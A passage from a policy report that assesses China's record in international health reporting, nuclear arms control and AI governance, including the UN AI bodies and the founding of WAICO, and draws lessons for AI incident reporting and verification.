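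The argument has some logic, since insurance does encourage risk-taking, but it doesn't explain the 2023 refusal. The balloon was Chinese, it had flown over American territory, and a call would not have encouraged patrols near China. Anger and embarrassment are more likely reasons, along with the difficulty of speaking before the Party leadership had settled on a position. Kastner and colleagues' bargaining theory also fits poorly. It implies that China would invest in such a line, but China has been willing to do without it for months at a time.

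### What made warnings faster

Outside detection did the most to speed up Chinese disclosure, because each time it made silence harder to maintain. In 2003 the WHO's field estimate and Jiang's letter came just before the corrected figures, and in 2020 the ProMED message prompted the WHO's request. The Thai case came a day before the confidential teleconference. In mid-January a Hong Kong professor sent China CDC evidence that the virus was spreading between people, then joined the expert team whose findings led to the public warning of 20 January.

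Local incentives usually discouraged early reporting. An official who raised a false alarm risked harming the local economy and his own chances of promotion, while one who stayed quiet might face no consequences. Doctors in Shanghai in 2013 did not face these risks, and their hospital reported a cluster of cases before anyone knew the cause. Political tension slowed military contact far more than health reporting. On 3 January 2020, during the US-China trade war, the director of China CDC told his American counterpart about the outbreak in Wuhan.

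Other governments also find early disclosure awkward. In 2024, the US agriculture department released genetic data on bird flu in cattle without the dates and places that researchers needed. In 2009, by contrast, American scientists published the first genome of that year's swine flu by 25 April, about ten days after identifying the virus, according to *Data, disease and diplomacy*.

An AI company would usually be the first to learn of an accident, as hospitals were in Wuhan, and both the company and local officials would have reasons to keep quiet. A short list of events that always require a warning through the AI incident channel would leave them less room to delay while they assess what happened, as such a list did for H7N9. Foreign governments would also need their own ways of detecting incidents, because China has disclosed the most when others already knew something.

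### The five questions

1. Did China join? Yes. It is bound by the health regulations, and it accepted the code for encounters at sea, the bilateral rules and the hotlines.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. It has used the WHO's ordinary procedures on health. It rejects the American view that military surveillance off its coast is lawful, which is the activity that the encounter rules are meant to make safer.
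3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. It reported H7N9 promptly, but its warning on Covid-19 was late and incomplete. Its ships have mostly followed the encounter rules, and its pilots often broke them until late 2023.
4. Did it accept outside checking? Partly. It has admitted WHO missions on terms it controls and refused an audit of its laboratories. Foreign doctors can detect an outbreak once it crosses the border, and American crews can film an intercept.
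5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? Partly. China has stayed in the WHO, which the United States left in January 2026. The military talks stopped in 2022 and took between sixteen and 25 months to resume.

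## Nuclear arms control: what China joined, refused and allowed others to check

Nuclear arms control limits military forces themselves, while hotlines and encounter rules govern how those forces behave when they meet. China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons, but it has joined the main treaty against their spread, signed the test ban, and let foreign inspectors into some of its nuclear plants.

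### From denouncing the treaty to joining it

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

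The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would have favoured China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, but the Chinese government denounced it as a device to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. The objection was probably sincere. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), by the physicist Hui Zhang, draws on Chinese sources to show that Mao's generation wanted the bomb to break that monopoly and resist nuclear blackmail.

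China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992. Joining the NPT required little of China, because the treaty does not require inspections of the five recognised nuclear powers. Staying out had become awkward, because France, the other holdout among the five, had announced in 1991 that it would join, and Chinese leaders wanted to end their isolation after the Tiananmen crackdown.

China gave up more by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Tests show whether a new warhead design works, and China had carried out 45 while the United States had carried out more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in knowledge. In the negotiations, Chinese diplomats sought an exception for "peaceful" explosions but dropped the demand. They also tried to make on-site inspections hard to launch, and won a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council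 must approve each one. China held its last announced test in July 1996 and signed in September, on the day the treaty opened. According to Zhang, China's present buildup relies on warhead designs that its scientists finished before testing stopped, which reduced the sacrifice.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban treaty, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Baker counted eight that had not done so in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification that November.

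### Pakistan

China's nuclear exports are the worst part of its record. American officials and A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, have said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s. China denies this. It had not yet joined the NPT, so the help would not have broken any treaty commitment.

In 1994 and 1995, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for enrichment centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory closed to inspectors. The NPT did cover this sale. American officials threatened sanctions. The Chinese government said it had not known of the sale and promised in May 1996 not to help any facility outside international inspection. The order was reportedly worth about $70,000, so the leadership may well have been unaware of it. Weiss and Wallace describe the same pattern in China's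 missile exports.

China then tightened its export controls, issuing regulations on nuclear exports in 1997 and on dual-use goods in 1998. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export restrictions. In 1997 it also promised the United States not to start new nuclear projects with Iran. China had a commercial reason to agree, because American companies could not sell it reactors until the president certified its conduct.

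The Suppliers Group tells its members not to sell reactors to countries that, like Pakistan, keep some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. When China joined, it was already committed to a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and other members accepted that. It later sold two more for the same site, claiming that the old agreement covered them, and two larger ones near Karachi. Work on a fifth Chashma reactor began in December 2024. China points out that IAEA inspectors monitor the reactors, but many members consider the later sales a breach of the group's guidelines, which are not legally binding.

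The United States weakened the same rule in 2008, when it persuaded the group to exempt India, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. The United States requested that exemption openly and the group approved it by consensus, whereas China relied on a contract that it has not published.

### Why openness looks dangerous

*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022), by Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, reviews public sources on Chinese thinking and practice. Chinese strategists usually begin their case for secrecy with the size of the country's arsenal.

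Suppose a state has 20 missiles in silos, roughly what China could aim at the continental United States in the 1990s. A rival that knows where they are fires two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Each silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving. On average fewer than one missile survives, and there is a 44 per cent chance that none do. A state with 400 silos would lose the same share but keep about 16 missiles, enough to devastate 16 cities. If the smaller state could hide its 20 missiles among 100 possible sites, its rival would need 200 warheads instead of 40. Inspectors who learned which sites held missiles would take that protection away.

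The United States and the Soviet Union could accept inspections because each had far more weapons than the other could destroy. They also introduced inspections gradually. Baker notes that the first treaties relied on satellites for verification, and that inspectors visited intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

China has accepted outside checks where they didn't touch its deterrent:

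- IAEA inspectors may visit civilian nuclear plants that China has put on a list, under an agreement in force since 1989. China added a protocol giving the agency more information in 2002.
- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, China admits international inspectors to its chemical factories.
- The test-ban treaty places eleven of its monitoring stations in China. The treaty's organisation certified the first at the end of 2016, twenty years after China signed.
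- In 1997 China, Russia and three Central Asian states agreed to limit their forces near their common borders, exchange data and inspect one another.

The border agreement is the most interesting of these, because it let foreign soldiers inspect Chinese army units. All the parties accepted similar limits, and none of them could use the inspections to disarm China. But China stopped reporting its stocks of civilian plutonium to the IAEA after 2017, while it was building reactors that could produce more.

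If weakness is the main reason for secrecy, a larger arsenal should make China more open. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* raises that possibility, at least for measures to reduce nuclear risks. There is little sign of greater openness yet. China's first white paper on arms control in twenty years, published in November 2025, acknowledges the buildup only tacitly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. Zhao said on the Sinica Podcast that China has never really explained its nuclear doctrine beyond a few principles from Mao's time, such as the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

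AI inspections would raise similar fears. Inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres could show Washington how far China lagged in computing power and which chips had evaded export controls. Baker proposes developing methods to check what chips are doing without exposing the software or data. These methods would protect a company's secrets, but the chip count would still be sensitive.

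### An arsenal that has doubled

China does not publish how many nuclear warheads it has. Outside estimates put the total at about 290 in 2019. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) gives around 620 for January 2026, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 600 for July, with more in production. In 2021, American researchers found China's three new missile fields in commercial satellite images. Zhang counts some 320 silos there.

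The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI notes that this would still be about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. The total of more than 5,000 warheads that news reports often give for each of those countries includes retired ones awaiting dismantling.

Zhang thinks China is adapting its nuclear force to a new adversary, while many officials in Washington think it is seeking parity or a force with which to coerce its neighbours. In his account, China designed its old force to retaliate against Soviet cities and stopped expanding it once it could do so. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat. They feared that accurate American missiles could destroy most of their force and American defences could intercept the rest. They decided on the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16.

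This explains the timing well, and American conduct gives the fear some basis. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and now plans the Golden Dome, a defence system that SIPRI reports could cost $1.2 trillion. But a force that can survive an attack is also more useful for coercion, so the silos alone don't show China's motive. The white paper's claim that China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security" doesn't show it either, since the minimum rises whenever the leadership sees a greater threat. If Washington scaled back its defences and China kept building at the same rate, Zhang's explanation would look much weaker.

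### Refusing limits

In 2020 the first Trump administration insisted that China join any extension of New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. China refused, citing its much smaller arsenal and the two larger powers' special responsibility to disarm (Panda, 2020, *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*). Fu Cong, who then headed arms control at the foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's level.

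With only a few hundred warheads, China can reasonably refuse to cut them in step with countries that have thousands. But the size of its arsenal doesn't explain why it won't discuss a common ceiling, since one at New START's level would have allowed China to more than double its present arsenal. Fear of inspection and a wish to keep its options open probably explain that refusal.

China and the United States each favour nuclear rules that suit their own forces. China prefers a treaty in which the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has declined to make that promise, partly because its allies rely on its nuclear protection against conventional attack. Such a promise would also be almost impossible to verify, unlike a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count.

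For about fifteen years the American defence department funded unofficial meetings where Chinese and American experts discussed nuclear strategy. The department stopped funding them in 2019 because Chinese participation was declining and China would not agree to official talks, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Officials from the two countries held talks in Washington in November 2023, a week before Xi and Biden's summit in California. China suspended the talks in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

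China had again linked talks to a separate dispute, though the suspension cost little. The two sides had held only one round, and American officials had complained that China did not respond to their proposals. The United States had also continued its arms sales throughout the period in which China agreed to talk. The suspension may have been a convenient way out of talks that Chinese officials had never much wanted.

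Narrower arrangements have done better. Since 2009 China and Russia have had an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. In September 2024, two months after suspending the talks, China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, although the two had no such agreement. Such notice reveals little about the rest of the arsenal and protects the sender from a mistaken response.

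### 2026: no treaty, an accusation and a promise to talk

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but in 2025 it offered to observe the limits for another year. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. In May, China and Russia jointly called Washington irresponsible for not replacing the old one, as The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reports. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because China had refused to join the replacement Trump wanted.

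Nuclear testing had also become a subject of dispute. In October 2025, minutes before he met Xi in South Korea, Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, according to The Nightly's *Trump and Xi ease off the trade war*. His energy secretary said days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 6 February 2026, an American under secretary of state accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, and China denied it.

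The test-ban organisation runs a network of about 300 sensor stations, although the treaty is not yet in force. It said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two tiny seismic events that day, too weak for anyone to identify the cause. The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, but it might miss a smaller test. Inspectors at China's test site could look for better evidence, but the treaty allows inspections only once it takes effect. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, which helps keep it from taking effect.

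In May Trump told reporters that he had presented Xi with a "denuclearization" proposal and received a very positive response. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport 2026) reports that China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. Trump also said that he was holding back a weapons package for Taiwan worth about $12 billion, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". Using arms sales as leverage could bring China back to the nuclear talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to suspend them again whenever it wants a sale stopped.

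Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and says the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on arms reductions. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

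The first sentence repeats the wording of the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which the five recognised nuclear powers issued seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promised dialogue is new, because China had refused since 2024 to discuss nuclear risks with the United States. China committed to talks about nuclear dangers but not about the size of its arsenal, which it has always resisted discussing.

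### When rivals share safety technology

Governments can also reduce nuclear danger by helping one another prevent accidents and theft. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied when the United States did this with its rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his conclusion that such help depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

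The standard example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. In the 1960s American officials could explain the basic idea to the Soviets, whose engineers could then build their own version. More advanced locks are part of the weapon's design, so explaining one in detail may reveal how the weapon works. Systems that track every gram of plutonium in a factory are also hard to share, because experts have to visit the site and work with its staff. That requires trust, which usually comes from years of earlier contact.

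The American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun to build such contacts. According to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), a State Department official asked the Department of Energy to establish them in July 1994. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with China's nuclear weapons academy on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on verifying arms control. The American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* reports that American visitors saw nearly all of China's weapons facilities, and that what they learned about its test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese warheads.

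American politics ended the laboratory exchange programme. In May 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about the W88 and six other American warheads (Congressional Research Service, *China*), which China denied. The committee also suggested that the exchanges were poorly controlled. Di Capua (1999), a Livermore scientist, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* that elaborate controls had existed from the start. He had an interest in defending his laboratory's work, but investigators later cleared the programme of any part in the alleged espionage.

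Cooperation later resumed on less sensitive topics. China and the United States opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. They also helped Ghana and Nigeria convert Chinese-built research reactors to fuel that is useless for bombs, and the old fuel went back to China. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford scientists' work with Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020 on risks such as nuclear terrorism. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit, rivalry has since derailed official cooperation at the training centre, but Chinese and American experts met there again in July 2026.

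Ding's account suggests that governments could share a general method for testing an AI model more easily than a safeguard built into the model itself. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that risk-management procedures and incident reporting are safer subjects than technical work. It also warns that experts who never meet while the subject is harmless will find it hard to start cooperating in an emergency.

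### The five questions

1. Did China join? Partly. It joined the NPT 24 years late and has signed but not ratified the test ban, as is true of the United States. It has refused every invitation to negotiate limits on its arsenal.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. It bargained to make test-ban inspections harder to launch and has stretched the exporters' guidelines to supply Pakistan. It campaigns for a treaty against first use through the UN.
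3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. No public evidence proves that it has broken its testing moratorium. The magnet sale broke its NPT commitments, and its controls improved afterwards, but the later reactor sales went against the guidelines it had accepted.
4. Did it accept outside checking? Partly. Inspectors visit civilian plants that China selects, and foreign satellites and seismic stations can watch its silos and test site. Nobody from outside may count its warheads.
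5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? Partly. China has stayed in the NPT and kept its moratorium through every dispute with Washington. The Americans ended the laboratory exchanges in 1999, and China ended the official talks in 2024 after a single round.

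## AI governance at the UN and in Shanghai

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a quarter of a century after other governments had settled its terms. Governments have yet to write most of the rules for AI, and China has taken part from the start. Since 2023 it has published its own principles, signed some international statements but not others, sponsored a UN resolution, and proposed and hosted WAICO.

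### The 2023 initiative and the summits

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. Under its principles, governments should give development and security equal weight, respect one another's sovereignty, test AI systems according to their risk, and keep humans in control. The initiative calls for developing countries to have more say and for the UN to discuss creating an international AI body. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before the announcement.

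The initiative sets no duties or deadlines. China submitted the same text to a UN commission two years later, in *Contribution by China* (2025), so its basic position had not changed.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of that agreement, but British ministers had said beforehand that they might keep some sessions for like-minded countries, so China may have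 been excluded.

The evidence from Seoul is clearer. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work out when a model's risks become severe, such as when it could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Chinese officials took part in the meeting but did not sign, and gave no detailed public explanation. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, and 15 other AI companies from around the world signed separate safety commitments there. Zhipu promised to publish the level of risk at which it would stop developing a model, which is more than its government has promised.

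At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance told delegates America's priority was to win the AI race. France tried again in November 2026 with the Paris Call, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". Neither China nor the United States was among its first signatories, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

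China has signed statements about dangers and principles, but not those that mention thresholds or outside tests. The United States signed the more specific text in Seoul under Biden and rejected a vaguer one under Trump. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) urged governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments, but neither China nor the United States has done this at a summit.

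### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In July it adopted a Chinese one on capacity building, meaning training, equipment and funding that help poorer countries use a technology or take part in governing it. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. The Chinese resolution covers only civilian AI and calls for an open and "non-discriminatory" business environment, another reference to export controls. China and Zambia later set up a Group of Friends to follow up on the resolution, and Basu counts eighty countries and UN entities as members.

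The UN General Assembly created two permanent AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence for governments, and its mandate requires it to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Neither can make rules, and Magliveras, a professor of international law, notes that governments are not discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI (2026).

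China supported both the panel and the Dialogue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the United States opposed them at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

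China risks little by being constructive here, because the two bodies can't inspect a Chinese laboratory or limit what it builds. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as largely about the gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before (quoted in allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Chinese offers of training and cheap models are likely to appeal most to those countries.

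### WAICO from proposal to treaty

At Shanghai's annual AI conference on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation, along with a 13-point plan for global governance. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan whose main diplomatic aim was to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Xi promoted the idea of the organisation at a Pacific summit that November. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai with Guterres present.

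WAICO will have a Council of all its members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, the Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 countries that had signed by November 2026 joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision.

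The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved it in November, before any other signatory had. Until two more do so, WAICO does not legally exist, although it has a headquarters. If it began with three members, two of them could meet and adopt decisions for the whole organisation, perhaps including its rules of procedure and budget. Magliveras thinks this would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. Most signatories may ratify at about the same time, but those that ratify late risk joining after the main decisions have been made.

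WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals, if the Council agrees and the money doesn't distort WAICO's aims. Chinese AI companies would be obvious donors. Members can leave with a year's notice.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the full list as of August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, with Russia counted under Asia.

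| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed two weeks later | Not on the August list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei | India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia |
| Africa | 10, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | Nigeria, Egypt, Angola |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | Mexico, Argentina, Chile |
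| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | Britain and every EU member |
| North America | None | None | United States, Canada |

According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, WAICO's 37 members account for nearly half of the world's people and territory. About two-fifths of those people live in China, the only member that builds models close to the frontier. WAICO therefore could not limit frontier AI outside China, even if its members wanted it to.

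The countries that did not sign are at least as informative as those that did. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not sign, though all three belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that also includes China. An article on Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, calls it surprising that only ten of Africa's 55 states signed at first, given China's supposed influence there. Its explanation that two of the ten, Ethiopia and Kenya, were repaying Chinese favours is weak, because Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and did not sign.

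Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new AI institutions. The July signatures weaken that claim, although signing commits a government to little. His broader point that these countries want to deal with several powers at once still holds. Indonesia and Kenya, for example, signed both the WAICO agreement and the Seoul ministerial statement that China declined to sign.

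### Safety and development in the agreement

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, and safety is one of its four purposes. Under Article 2, members will "collectively address AI risks" and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The other three purposes concern access to AI, cooperation and closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

The balance tips further towards development in Article 3, which lists WAICO's tasks:

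- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it
- capacity building
- aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards
- joint research and open-source software
- promoting global governance in step with the UN
- working with other international organisations

None of these tasks involves testing models, investigating accidents or warning other members about them. The common rules and standards could cover safety, but the agreement doesn't require that. SESEC likewise lists capacity building as WAICO's first priority, followed by matching supply with demand and supporting the UN.

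China's explanation is that unequal access to AI is itself a danger. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), by Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, describes this view. In his speech at the conference, Xi warned of a "new historical injustice in AI" and offered training courses, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. These are real benefits, but none would stop a frontier model from escaping its developers' control.

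For most members, though, safety starts with knowing whether an imported model works. The UN panel reported in November 2026 that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A country that can test models in its own languages will find problems that a laboratory in California or Hangzhou won't notice. According to several studies cited by Blablová, some leading Chinese models are also easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO used its training budget to teach members how to test models, it could improve safety without new rules, and Chinese companies would hear about the faults from their customers.

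### Complement or rival

Chinese officials present WAICO as an addition to the UN. An opinion piece by the state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), called it "complementary, not contradictory". The agreement supports this, since it requires WAICO to work towards convergence with the UN process and lets any state apply to join. In a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. This was partly courtesy, because he needs Chinese support for his own AI bodies.

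Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. He thinks WAICO can normalise Chinese approaches to AI among its members, who would then promote them in more important forums. The American opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) criticises China for putting "World" in the organisation's name and leaving out the United States. But any state can apply for membership, and the same article reports that China joined the United States and the rest of the G20 in a statement on emerging technologies on 2 September.

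The two readings are partly compatible. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree positions with friendly governments and then take them to the UN, which would make it both a complement to the UN and a bloc within it. China already negotiates this way on climate and internet governance, where it works through groups of developing countries. Those groups include other large countries, such as India, that can say no to China. India's absence makes WAICO easier for China to lead but less useful as a voice for the developing world.

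Blablová is more sceptical of both readings. She thinks WAICO so far consists mostly of projects China was already running with individual countries, such as the AI cooperation centre in Laos. She also thinks Chinese rules are more likely to spread through Chinese products than through documents. China's leading laboratories publish many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. These models are popular in poorer countries because they cost little. A government that builds its services on such a model also adopts some of the developers' choices about which topics are off limits.

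WAICO has a treaty and a voting procedure, so it could gain the authority that the World Internet Conference never had. It would become a rival if it wrote technical standards that conflicted with those of ISO and IEC, or if China began blocking work at the UN that it wanted done in Shanghai instead. There is no sign of either yet.

### AI standards abroad and at home

ISO and IEC created a joint committee, SC 42, in 2017 to write their AI standards. The American standards institute ANSI holds its secretariat. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chairman, an American nominee, worked for Huawei. Chinese experts have since led some of its work, including a standard on systems that organise knowledge for computers to use.

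Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company that follows it names the people responsible for its AI systems, assesses their risks, and keeps records that an auditor can check. China adopted it as a national standard in 2024 without changing the content. China did the opposite with WAPI, the Wi-Fi standard it tried to impose by decree, but the stakes are lower with ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers how a company manages AI and sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

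China's own rules are stricter on what chatbots say. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, explains how to prepare for the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers must find at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers acceptable. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy.

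Regulators can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, so companies take these tests seriously. But the rules cover only services offered to the public, so a laboratory that builds a more powerful model and uses it only internally does not have to register it. Weiss and Wallace's theory predicts this pattern, because laboratory accidents have not yet become a central issue for the Party.

Frontier risks appear mainly in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024. The second version, a year later, gave more attention to loss of human control and to AI helping people make weapons. Officials released the third on 14 September 2026, with a revised classification of risks and new recommendations, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). A foreign ministry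 spokesman mentioned it the next day, when a reporter asked about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. He spoke of keeping AI from "getting out of control" but did not say whether China would slow down too. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but they and Chinese regulators can use it to see which dangers to look for, and foreigners can compare it with their own texts.

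The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the Paris summit, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the British and American government institutes that test AI models. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the state institute that backed New IP at the ITU. Some of its members do serious research on dangerous capabilities, but the association has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay its release. In practice, it gives foreign safety researchers a point of contact and Chinese experts a way to raise concerns with their government.

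### The call from Bridgetown

At an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN organised in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent, credible oversight" (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

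The Chinese government does not appear to have answered him directly. The closest it came was a day later, when Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, spoke in a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. Fu said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), the fuller, Chinese-language account of his speech. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and to promote frameworks and standards based on broad consensus. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers. The account does not mention the one-year deadline or independent oversight.

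Guterres had repeated his proposal at the same debate, asking for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Fu therefore could have supported verification but, as far as the reports show, did not. This is weak evidence of opposition, because the debate was about armed conflict and news agencies shorten speeches. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Bridgetown summit, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), left out the deadline but included the independent oversight, so the idea is not taboo in the state press.

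Fu's insistence on broad consensus could matter more than his silence. A framework that needs nearly everyone's agreement can't be finished in a year if one large power objects, and the United States has opposed even a scientific panel. China can therefore support the framework in general terms without deciding whether to admit evaluators, a decision it eventually had to make over climate.

### The five questions

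1. Did China join? Yes. It signed the Bletchley and Paris summit statements, supports both UN bodies and founded WAICO. It did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. There were few rules to change. It has pressed for governments to decide through the UN and has written its objections to export controls into the texts it sponsors. If WAICO starts to issue rules that conflict with those of other bodies, the answer becomes yes.
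3. Did it keep its promises? It is too early to say. China has published safety guidance and begun to ratify WAICO, but most of its international promises are too general for anyone to show that it has broken them.
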